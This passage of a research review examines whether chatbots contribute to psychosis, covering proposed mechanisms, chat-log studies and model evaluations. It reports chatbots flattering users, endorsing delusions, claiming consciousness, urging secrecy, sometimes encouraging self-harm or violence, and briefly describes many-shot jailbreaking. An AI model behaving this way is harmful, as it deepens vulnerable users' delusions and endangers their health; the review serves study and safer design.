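Some evidence supports the first step. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how users rated their own mood. But this effect was on ordinary mood, and most people whose mood improves don't become manic. The step from lost sleep to psychotic symptoms has much stronger support, but it isn't specific to chatbots.

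In this account, a chatbot can do harm without convincing the user of anything. Morrin and colleagues know of cases resembling mania in which compulsive use did more harm than any belief. The users were absorbed in a project they had developed with the chatbot, which felt enormously important to them. They neglected food, sleep and other people, but they weren't necessarily deluded.

Morrin and colleagues also report that people often seem to use a chatbot more heavily before their conviction grows, and that night-time use and short sleep often accompany the change. They caution that a developing illness could produce the same sequence. Some published cases don't follow this pattern. Ms. A was short of sleep before she opened the chatbot, and the Danish student who thought he could save Europe was elated but slept fairly normally, according to his smartwatch.

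### When nobody objects

People usually test a strange idea by telling someone else. Suppose the man with the theory about prime numbers also tells a friend who teaches mathematics, and treats each of her objections as half as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. Seven agreements from the chatbot and seven objections from her would leave his confidence at its original 1 per cent. With only three objections it would rise to about 14 per cent, and with none to 56. Losing one of her objections therefore raises his confidence as much as gaining one more agreement from the chatbot.

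Before chatbots, the psychologist Philippa Garety and colleagues argued that isolation helps to maintain delusions by cutting people off from more ordinary explanations of their experiences. According to Dohnány and colleagues, a socially anxious person may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them and has no needs of its own to consider. If they dislike its answers, they can give it new instructions or start again. Augustin and colleagues add that a human listener eventually gets tired or irritated, which ends the conversation, whereas a chatbot can explore a worrying idea indefinitely.

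The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier is weaker than the evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots. But users who haven't lost any friends still won't hear their friends' objections if they keep the idea to themselves, much as ChatGPT urged the Danish student to do. Researchers could miss this if they ask only how many friends a user has. Asking who else had heard about the idea, and when, would be more useful.

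Objections can also lose their effect once a delusion includes the person who makes them. Augustin and colleagues cite press reports about a man who suspected he was under surveillance. His mother became angry when he switched off a printer they shared, and the chatbot suggested that her reaction was typical of someone "protecting a surveillance asset". After that, each objection she made gave him more evidence against her. A friend's doubts are therefore likely to help most in the early weeks, before the user has a reason to distrust the friend.

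### Coincidences that seem to mean something

The accounts based on agreement and isolation start with an idea, but many psychoses start with a feeling that neutral events are important and personally meaningful, which psychiatrists call aberrant salience. A man might notice three red cars in a row and feel sure that they mean something, though he can't say what. The leading explanation is that faulty signalling by dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain mark what deserves attention, makes trivial things seem to matter. The person then develops a delusion to explain why they matter.

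A chatbot could provide that explanation. The man who suspected surveillance asked his chatbot to check the receipt from a Chinese meal for hidden messages. Its reply listed supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. Shah and Morrin suggest a similar process in the British patient who became psychotic after taking mushrooms and other drugs. The chatbot's grandiose replies may have made his thoughts seem even more significant, and his delusions may have grown as he tried to make sense of that feeling.

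A chatbot might also create some of the coincidences. If it has a memory, it can mention a dead grandmother the user forgot telling it about. Irrelevant details also affect language models' answers. Augustin and colleagues describe a test in which researchers told GPT-4o that a man liked yellow and asked it to complete a sentence about his job. It answered that he was a school bus driver. Most people would find this odd or funny, but someone already looking for signs might notice such connections everywhere.

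*Speaking to no one*, a theoretical paper, proposes that the user's central mistake is about what the chatbot is, and not necessarily about the world. In this account, the user takes fluent, consistent replies as evidence that someone is there, and the replies then feel like confirmation whatever they are about. This would explain why correcting individual claims often fails. It also fits the case of the software developer who decided that her husband was writing the chatbot's messages, since there is no sign that the chatbot told her so.

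If dopamine is involved, people whose dopamine is already high should be more easily affected. Morrin and colleagues note that the early cases include people taking stimulants and patients with Parkinson's disease on drugs that mimic dopamine. They offer this only as a hypothesis, and these cases are weak evidence for it because both kinds of drug can cause psychosis without a chatbot.

The order of events also distinguishes aberrant salience from persuasion. If a chatbot persuades someone, its agreement should come before the strange feelings. If aberrant salience comes first, the user's early messages should already mention odd coincidences or a sense that something is about to happen. By then the person may be in a prodrome, and the chatbot would be helping to shape an illness that had already begun.

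### Is a persuaded person ill?

The main objection to the persuasion account is that psychosis is more than a mistaken belief. People often believe false things because someone they trust told them so, without being psychotic. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user would give up her false belief if she received enough impartial evidence, whereas a deluded person would not. Hudon and Stip describe a tradition in psychiatry in which psychosis is mainly a change in how a person experiences the self and the world. Everything may look the same but feel empty or dreamlike. It is hard to see how agreement about prime numbers could cause such a change, so on this view a flattering chatbot should produce eccentric beliefs but not psychosis.

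Mehta and colleagues point out that beliefs resembling delusions are fairly common in the general population, and that psychiatric patients differ mainly in being more convinced of theirs, more preoccupied with them and more distressed by them. A chatbot that keeps discussing a belief with someone for weeks could increase conviction and preoccupation until a harmless oddity becomes a clinical problem. But conviction and preoccupation aren't enough to make someone ill, since a new religious convert or a scientist close to a discovery may have plenty of both.

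A belief can start physical processes that cause illness, such as sleep loss. A man who thinks he has broken the world's encryption has good reason to be excited, then frightened, and to stay up all night. After a week of sleeping two or three hours a night, he may become certain that the cars outside belong to the secret service. The chatbot talked him into the belief about encryption, but he might still have given it up if a mathematician had shown him the error. The belief about the cars is a delusion, and it could develop even if the chatbot never mentioned cars.

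Brooks's case supports both the objection and this answer. The New York Times reported that he gave up his theory after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false. His belief was therefore not a delusion in the strict sense. But while he held it, he became paranoid and stopped sleeping properly, and he might have become much more ill had he continued for another month. Torres's case shows another route from conversation to illness. Chandra and colleagues report that he took more ketamine on his chatbot's advice, and ketamine can cause psychotic symptoms by itself.

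Persuasion alone probably seldom causes psychosis, but a chatbot could still contribute to it. A false belief that keeps someone awake for a week could trigger an episode, just as a bereavement could. Absorption in a religious awakening or a brilliant business plan could do the same. The main difference with a chatbot is that it can help almost anyone develop such a belief, at any hour, with nobody else involved.

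### Who would be at risk, and what should happen?

The four processes differ in how much prior vulnerability they require. Selective agreement can mislead even an ideally rational person, so people can form odd convictions without any mental weakness. Augustin and colleagues accordingly compare new beliefs in previously healthy users with conspiracy theories and cults, and invoke the reasoning problems seen in schizophrenia only for people who were already vulnerable. Developing psychosis, however, probably requires some vulnerability, except perhaps after extreme sleep loss or heavy drug use.

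| Process | Is prior vulnerability necessary? | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Belief reinforcement | Not for an odd conviction, but probably for psychosis | Conviction grows with agreement even in people who sleep well, and falls when they see the chatbot agree with the opposite view |
| Excitement and lost sleep | Usually, especially a liability to mania | Mood rises and sleep falls before delusions appear, and a night-time limit helps even if the chatbot stays agreeable |
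| Loss of other people's objections | Not for an odd conviction, but probably for psychosis | Risk is highest in people who tell nobody else, and telling a trusted friend early reduces conviction |
| Aberrant salience | Usually, or else a drug that affects dopamine | Users report strange coincidences before the chatbot endorses anything, and medicine helps more than argument |

Researchers could test several of these predictions together by comparing dated chat logs with sleep records and messages to friends. If the chatbot first agreed with the idea, and the user then slept less and only later began to see hidden meanings, persuasion could plausibly have started the illness. If the user was already sleeping badly and finding messages in number plates before the chatbot agreed, the illness more likely began before the chatbot played a part.

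A break from the chatbot may also help show whether a user is ill or has only been persuaded. Morrin and colleagues report that even a short break can weaken some users' conviction, while others remain deluded. They think persistent delusions may point to an underlying vulnerability that the episode has activated. A user who doubts the theory after three days offline and two good nights' sleep was probably never far into psychosis, but one who spends those days explaining that the chatbot's silence is a message needs to see a psychiatrist, whatever caused the belief.

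## Do chatbots in fact strengthen delusional ideas?

Chatbots have often endorsed delusional ideas and added to them, both in real conversations and in tests. Some models from late 2025 and 2026 do this far less than GPT-4o did, though none of them avoids it entirely. It is harder to show that this strengthened anyone's beliefs, because the real conversations all come from people who came to harm, and most tests use simulated users, which can't become ill.

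### What 19 people's chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. Mehta and colleagues appear to have used messages from the same 19 people to estimate how user and chatbot influence each other, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

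Some participants volunteered through an online survey on how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, which was open from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support group that also supplied Morrin and colleagues with their 185 accounts, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Most of the chats (81 per cent) were with GPT-4o.

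There were too many messages to read by hand, so the team defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a language model score every message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted each definition. A score of 7 or more usually counted as a match, though some behaviours needed a 9. People checked 560 of these judgements and agreed with 78 per cent of them. The table gives the share of a participant's chatbot messages that the model flagged, averaged across participants, and how many of the flags in the checked sample the human raters confirmed.

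| What the chatbot's message did | Share flagged | Flags confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Brought in themes such as awakening or cosmic consciousness | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Gave the user or the user's ideas grand importance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Overstated its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a wildly implausible belief | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
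| Claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Explained away contrary evidence | 2.7% | None in the sample |

The figure for grand importance is the closest measure of how often the chatbot made the user's ideas seem more important, but it is also the least reliable. If raters would confirm only 4 in every 13 of all the flags, the true share is about 12 per cent rather than 37.5. The figure for claims of consciousness is much more reliable.

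The model flagged 29.4 per cent of the chatbots' messages for endorsing an implausible belief, compared with 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. A long reply has more room for a strange claim than a short question, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots were more prone to endorsing such beliefs than the users. But the chatbots' rate is evidence that they did more than listen. One participant showed the chatbot articles and comments from acquaintances that disputed its sentience. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress.

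The chatbots' replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in reply to 56 per cent of these, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in reply to about 10 per cent. It encouraged violence in reply to a third of the 82 messages about violence towards others. (One passage of the paper gives this figure as 17 per cent, which is apparently the share of replies that discouraged violence.) Only two users sent five or more of these messages, so the one-third figure is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

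After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same stage. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep writing.

The study's main weakness is its lack of a comparison group. A chatbot might also give praise 65 per cent of the time when it helps someone plan a garden. To learn which behaviours matter, researchers would need logs from people who talked to the same models for just as many hours and stayed well. If the chatbots had praised both groups equally but claimed to be conscious mainly when talking to people who became delusional, praise alone would be a poor explanation. Jared Moore was suitably careful when he told Harrison Dupré (2026), for *Huge Study of Chats Between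 Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these episodes.

### The GPT-4o episode

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and changed it several times afterwards. An update on 25 April 2025 made it praise users lavishly, whatever they wrote. Many users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explained in May that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

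Withdrawing the update didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o had endorsed delusions from the start. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the original version from May 2024. On a scale from 0 to 3, human raters gave it an average of 1.00 for flattery but 2.13 for accepting delusional ideas as true. When a test message described thoughts that someone else had put into the user's head, a classic symptom of schizophrenia, GPT-4o called this a "fascinating development". Making a chatbot much less flattering may therefore not stop it from confirming delusions.

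In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users found the new model cold, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o in 2026.

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own evaluation of a revised GPT-5. Mental health experts compared 677 answers to difficult messages and found 39 per cent fewer undesired answers from the revised model than from GPT-4o. In a separate automated test on hard cases, the revised model followed OpenAI's guidelines 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the August version of GPT-5.

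OpenAI wrote the guidelines, chose the cases and built the grader for the automated test, so its result needs caution even though it looks far more impressive, with failures falling from 73 per cent to 8. The experts' result is the more cautious guide, although the experts agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The August version's low score is also informative because outside researchers were testing that version at about the same time.

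### One message at a time

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that someone with psychotic symptoms might send, based on an interview that clinicians use to assess the risk of psychosis. They paired each message with a control of similar length, structure and content but without the psychotic element. On 28 and 29 August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it. When their ratings differed by one step, the researchers kept the one more favourable to ChatGPT.

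With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for replies to psychotic messages as for replies to control messages. They were 14 times as high with GPT-4o and 9 times as high with GPT-5. These are odds ratios, so they don't mean that flawed replies were 43 times as common. If 10 per cent of control messages got a flawed reply, for example, 9 times the odds would mean flawed replies to 50 per cent of psychotic messages, and 43 times the odds would mean 83 per cent.

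The margins of error are wide and overlap (18 to 113 for the free version, 4 to 21 for GPT-5), though a direct comparison found GPT-5 better. Ordinary messages are also easier to answer well than psychotic ones, so some gap between the two was inevitable. Clinicians found fault with many replies from every version, which is the more useful result. In an exploratory analysis, ChatGPT did worse with grandiose or disorganised messages than with delusional ones. The result for grandiose messages fits the reported cases, many of which involve people who thought they had made a great discovery. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) adds that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared.

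### The app and the programming interface

Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface, or API, which lets software send it messages directly. Ordinary users talk to it through an app or website, where the company can add hidden instructions and safety filters. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether the app and the API give different results. They used 14 opening messages on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, a special destiny and homemade physics. They tried each message on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the app and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and research assistants graded every reply.

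In the app, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5, such as reinforcing a delusion or escalating the drama. ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while ChatGPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on and the user got worse.

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app. It showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour and suggested outside help only a fortieth as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in the app. An API test would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5, although ChatGPT-5 was also better in the app.

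Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results for the same opening messages from mid-August. In August, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name hadn't changed. OpenAI's revisions that autumn probably explain the change. A test result may therefore be out of date within weeks, and users have no easy way to know.

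The human graders agreed only moderately with each other (a correlation of 0.41 for individual behaviours), so small differences between models mean little. The threefold difference in the app is more convincing because it remained whichever grader the researchers used.

### Why a long history changes the answer

Most tests are much shorter than the conversations in which people became delusional. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early benchmark, the scripted user has fixed and grandiose beliefs by the seventh to ninth turn. The longest conversation in Moore and colleagues' logs ran to 5,067 messages.

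The length of a conversation matters because a chatbot bases each reply on what has been said so far, up to a limit called its context window. The first version of ChatGPT could take in about 3,000 words, so it soon lost the beginning of a long exchange. Some newer models can take in hundreds of thousands. If a user opens with "Are you conscious?", the model can draw only on its training, which usually leads to a modest answer. If the user asks the same question after a hundred turns in which the chatbot has called itself an awakened mind, those turns also shape the reply, and another claim of awakening is the most natural continuation.

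People who try to defeat safety training exploit the same property. In many-shot jailbreaking, they fill the context window with examples of a forbidden behaviour, and the more examples they include, the more likely the model is to repeat it. In a delusional conversation, every earlier reply that endorsed the delusion works as an example, even though the user isn't trying to trick the chatbot.

Nicholls and colleagues measured the effect with one invented user, Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. A researcher played Lee in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 in the ordinary ChatGPT app in September 2025. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed that it was becoming conscious. The team then gave this history to five models as if each had written Anima's replies itself, and followed it with test messages about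 topics such as stopping medication or avoiding family. They tested most of these messages in three conditions, with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Raters who didn't know which model had written each answer scored it from 0 to 3 for risky and for protective behaviour.

| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change; risky from the first message |
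| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off |

With no conversation history, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness. With the full history, it described itself as "an emergent mind". Gemini 3 Pro often gave Lee protective advice without questioning his delusion. After 50 turns, it urged him to keep taking his mood stabilisers, telling him that they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. This might persuade him to take them for a night, but it also gives him another reason to believe in the simulation.

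Grok could reinforce a delusional idea without any earlier conversation. When a first message described a reflection that had become an evil being, Grok told the user to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. In its hidden working notes, it sometimes wrote that the user seemed to be role-playing, but it never asked whether they were.

The two safer models treated the same conversation history as evidence that something was wrong. GPT-5.2 quoted Lee's remark that the chatbot was the only thing he was still certain of and called it a red flag. It also apologised for replies it had not written and said it should have redirected him earlier. A long delusional conversation therefore doesn't have to make a chatbot's replies worse. The effect depends on whether the chatbot was trained to continue such conversations or to recognise them.

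These results come from one fictional man, and the researchers collected only one response for nearly every combination of model, history and message. They repeated two of the combinations five times and got mostly the same response. The differences between the two groups of models are also too large to be due to chance. But Lee's conversation was planned to escalate towards an obvious crisis, which may have made the crisis easier to recognise than a real one.

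### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations rather than invented users. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions. After each user message, they asked a different model to reply, and a language model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviours. The next test went back to the original log, so the new reply never affected the user's later messages.

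The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour in 86 per cent of the relevant replies, while GPT-5.4 did so in 16 per cent. Delusional behaviour here includes mystical themes and claims of consciousness as well as endorsing false beliefs. Comparing the two rates overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked the excerpts for containing bad replies. The rate would therefore fall on a rerun even if the models had not improved. When the researchers gave the same excerpts to GPT-4o again, its rate was only 50 per cent, although it had written most of the original replies. A fairer estimate is a fall from 50 per cent to 16, which is still large.

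Some other companies' models did much worse, with rates of 64 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20 that doesn't reason before it answers. But a small version of Qwen, a Chinese model, had a rate of about 13 per cent, slightly lower than GPT-5.4's. Newer and larger models weren't always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, had a rate of 32 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness to the user, or behaved in similar ways, in 27 per cent of the relevant replies, about twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

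Letting a model reason before answering made little difference. A larger version of Qwen, like Grok, treated a possible delusion as fiction. It reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but that within the story it was alive through the user's love.

Longer chat histories made some chatbot behaviours more common. With 350 earlier messages added, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41 per cent of the time when a user mentioned suicide, up from 30 per cent. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour in the chatbots' replies by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour.

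This seems to conflict with GPT-5.2's safer replies when given more history. But that improvement came between no history and 50 turns, whereas most of the *DelusionEval* excerpts already included several messages before the reply. Perhaps some history helps a model detect a problem, but hundreds of further messages make its replies less cautious. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score fell slightly after 50 turns, which would fit this explanation but could easily be chance.

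*DelusionEval* leaves out the companies' hidden instructions and the memory of past conversations that many apps now have. Moore and colleagues think it may therefore underestimate how badly some chatbots behave in real use. The test could also make a new model look worse than it is, because that model might never have let the conversation reach the point being tested.

### How long does a model take to notice?

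People developing psychosis rarely start with messages as plain as those in the single-message test. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and sleepless. He starts with mildly odd experiences and gradually becomes psychotic, and his suspicions centre on technology, including the chatbot. The researchers sent the same messages to 15 models in late 2025. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply took his questions at face value or treated them as a possible sign of illness.

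Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 first raised the possibility of illness between days 3 and 6. The two versions of GPT-5.1 first did so on days 7 and 14, but not consistently until the fourth week or just before it. GPT-4o took until day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro until day 26. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. Sonnet 4.5 came out about four months after Sonnet 4, so a company can change this behaviour quickly.

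Models that noticed the problem didn't always give the same advice. The GPT-5.1 models offered a lot of comfort and information but never suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 told him to take a break on day 3 and on nearly every day after that, which the researchers consider premature. Nobody knows which approach would help more. If he gets only comfort, he may stay up talking to the chatbot, but if he hears on day 3 that he needs a doctor, he may switch to another one.

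Each model had only one conversation, so repeating the test could change the exact days. But the results broadly agree with the other studies, and that agreement is more convincing than any single score. In each test that included them, recent GPT and Claude models did better than GPT-4o, and Gemini and Grok models did worse than the recent GPT models.

### How far do the results apply to newer models?

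The newest models in these tests are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Their makers have released others since, and the results don't necessarily apply to those. The rate of delusional behaviour rose from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, for example.

Companies' own reports on new models could fill the gap, but they differ in what they measure. According to Nicholls and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 included a test for encouraging users' delusions and showed a marked improvement over the previous generation, while Google's safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro focused on catastrophic risks instead. Opus 4.5 then did well in the outside test and Gemini 3 Pro did badly. Two models are too few to show that measuring the problem leads a company to fix it, but a company that doesn't measure it is less likely to notice when an update makes it worse, as OpenAI found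 in April 2025.

### Does endorsement make the belief stronger?

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot affirmed a delusion, but not that this strengthened anyone's belief in it. When Kimi K2 plays a user who grows more convinced, it generates text that fits its instructions and the conversation so far. One of its characters accepted ChatGPT-5's advice to seek help, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded as if this were normal. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language in simulated conversations grew much less when the researchers adjusted the chatbot's replies to a running score of how delusional the user seemed. This is a promising idea for a safeguard, but because the users were simulated, the result doesn't show whether it would weaken a real person's conviction.

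Scripted users have the opposite limitation, because their messages don't depend on the chatbot's replies. The man in the 30-day test sends the same message on day 20 whether the chatbot spent the previous week agreeing with him or urging him to see a doctor, so the test can't show whether a good answer on day 6 would have prevented the messages that followed.

The evidence on whether chatbots strengthen people's delusional beliefs is indirect. In experiments with healthy people, selective agreement made participants overconfident about a number puzzle, and four weeks of using a warm chatbot made participants slightly more inclined to think that AI is conscious. In the chat logs, delusional messages from the chatbot tended to come before more delusional messages from the user. These findings, together with how often chatbots endorsed delusions, make it likely that chatbots strengthened some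 people's delusional beliefs. The evidence doesn't show by how much, or whether those people would have become just as convinced without a chatbot.

A safer reply may not weaken a delusion, either. GPT-5.2 refused to write a letter explaining the simulation to Lee's family and instead drafted one saying that he had been frightened and wasn't coping alone. The letter is good, but a man certain he can edit reality might never send it. He might also decide that someone had tampered with the chatbot, or take his question to a model that agreed with him.

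A trial that gives half of a group of heavy users a less agreeable chatbot could also enrol consenting patients who already have delusions. Each week, staff who didn't know which patients had the less agreeable chatbot could ask each patient how sure they were of their beliefs. Because these patients would already have delusions, the results could show whether chatbots strengthen delusions but not whether they start them.

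## Which signs could a model watch for, and how far can they be trusted?

A safer reply helps only if the chatbot gives it to the right person at the right time. A novelist and a man in his first week of mania might both write at 3 a.m., in almost the same words, that a secret code runs through the city's street names. Telling them apart early could matter a great deal, because the chatbot might then steer someone towards help before a first episode. Sterna and colleagues cite research in which psychotherapy during the prodrome, the period of early symptoms before psychosis, substantially reduced the share of people who went on to develop psychosis.

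### The candidate signs

A chatbot could watch what users write, how they write it, when and how much they use the service, and what they mention about the rest of their lives. In the table, early signs can appear during the prodrome, and late signs usually appear once the person is already psychotic or manic. The timings are rough because they rest mostly on case reports and what clinicians know about psychosis in general.

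| Sign | Evidence | Early or late? | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: a special mission or great discovery | Pseudoscientific theories in 9 of 19 chat logs from delusional users | In between; late once the person acts on it | Ambition, religion, amateur science, fiction |
| Content: hidden messages, or being watched | Feeling watched in 3 of the 19 logs | Early as a suspicion, late as a certainty | A real stalker, puzzles, a thriller plot |
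| Content: thoughts that others insert or steal | A classic symptom of schizophrenia | Usually late | Metaphor, song lyrics, a question about a relative |
| Content: a secret bond with a conscious AI | All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient | In between | Role-play, philosophy, loneliness |
| Form: pressured writing, with racing ideas | Known from patients' speech, including Ms. A's | Late, mainly in mania | Excitement, coffee, dictation |
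| Form: disconnected writing | Speech studies conflict | Sometimes early | A second language, a small keyboard, poetry |
| Use: rising volume | More frequent use among young adults with possible early signs | Sometimes early | A deadline, a new job, a long illness |
| Use: night hours | Case reports | Often early | Shift work, a new baby, another time zone |
| Use: one unbroken theme | Case reports | In between | A thesis, a lawsuit, a hobby |
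| Circumstances: lost sleep | Both a trigger and an early symptom | Early | Shift work, a new baby, pain |
| Circumstances: drugs, or stopped medication | Some drugs cause psychosis; stopping antipsychotics can bring a relapse | Before or at the start | Occasional use, a change the doctor agreed to |
| Circumstances: bereavement, or withdrawal from others | Linked to first episodes, though withdrawal may be a symptom | Early | Ordinary grief, exams, a move to a new city |

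The evidence on content comes mainly from the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. Six users had verbal or behavioural rituals, and some participants wrote elaborate coded messages to carry "their" chatbot's personality into a new conversation. Two felt they had to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. These signs look more specific than a remark about machine consciousness. But people who enjoy role-play also paste character descriptions from one chat into the next, and without logs from healthy users nobody knows how common these signs are. Moore and colleagues warn that their list describes what happened to these users and can't be used to classify a conversation as delusional.

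Fiction is especially hard to rule out. The team revised its instructions many times to get a language model to separate role-play from sincere statements. Even so, two researchers who checked the 133 messages the model had flagged as violent thoughts rejected 51 of them. A user who frames a conversation as fiction may also still be unwell. One participant started by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

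Psychiatrists have better evidence about symptoms they assess in person. *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* pooled data on 3,739 people at high risk from 26 studies. Unusual thought content, perceptual abnormalities and disorganised speech were each associated with a later psychotic episode. However, a trained interviewer had asked these people what they meant and how sure they were. The results also may not carry over to the general public, because everyone in the studies was already at high risk.

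The earliest signs tend to be the least specific. Bad sleep, anxiety and withdrawal from friends can precede psychosis, but they are also common under ordinary stress, such as before final exams. A firm belief that aircraft are stealing one's thoughts is a much more specific sign, but someone who holds it is probably already psychotic. Stopping antipsychotic medication is a useful warning sign in someone with a known illness, but it doesn't apply to people with no psychiatric history, who wouldn't be taking it.

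### Can software detect psychosis from language?

Researchers have tried to detect psychosis automatically, mostly from recorded speech. Zhang, Carrió and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 15 studies with 1,313 participants and reported accuracies of 79 to 100 per cent for predicting psychosis, but only three of the studies were designed to test prediction. *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia* covers the easier task of distinguishing already diagnosed patients from healthy people.

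Two other studies used what people had typed before their first psychiatric admission. For *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images*, Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues (2020) collected 3.4 million Facebook messages from 223 patients and healthy volunteers. For *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process*, Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) used Google searches from the four weeks before admission.

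| Material | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 34 at high risk, 5 of whom became psychotic | Predict psychosis | 100% correct |
| Speech from two sites | 93 at high risk | Predict psychosis | 79–83% correct |
| Interviews | 133 Spanish speakers, some healthy and some ill | Recognise diagnosed schizophrenia | 86% correct |
| Interviews | 94 patients, 73 healthy people | Recognise diagnosed schizophrenia-type illness | 85% correct |
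| Facebook messages and photos | 79 patients, 70 healthy people | Recognise schizophrenia-type illness before first admission | Ranked a patient above a healthy person 76% of the time |
| Google searches | 42 patients, 74 healthy people | The same | Ranked a patient above a healthy person 74% of the time |

In the last two rows, guessing would score 50 per cent.

The perfect score is the least convincing result. Only five of the 34 people developed psychosis, so a rule that predicted "no psychosis" for everyone would have been right 29 times (85 per cent). *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* reports that the researchers tested their classifier on the same people they had used to build it. With so few cases, a computer can easily find some combination of features that fits those five and nobody else.

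Findings also conflict on which features matter. The most commonly used is semantic coherence, or how closely each phrase relates in meaning to the one before. In the review by Zhang and colleagues, three studies found it lower in people at high risk than in healthy people, one found it mostly normal and one found it higher.

Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, recorded 45-second speeches by 41 young people at high risk of psychosis and found no clear difference in coherence between those who became psychotic and those who recovered. The 12 who became psychotic spoke fewer words per minute and hesitated more. A classifier identified those who would recover with a balanced accuracy of 85 per cent, but the margin of error ran from 51 to 94 per cent, and chance is 50.

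Pauses and hesitations don't show up in typed messages, which people can also edit, spell-check or have a chatbot write for them. More seriously, this research mostly concerns schizophrenia, in which speech can become sparse or disjointed. Many of the reported chatbot cases look more like mania, in which people tend to say more, and disordered thought was rare among them. Software trained to detect schizophrenia might have rated the Danish student who thought he could save Europe as fluent.

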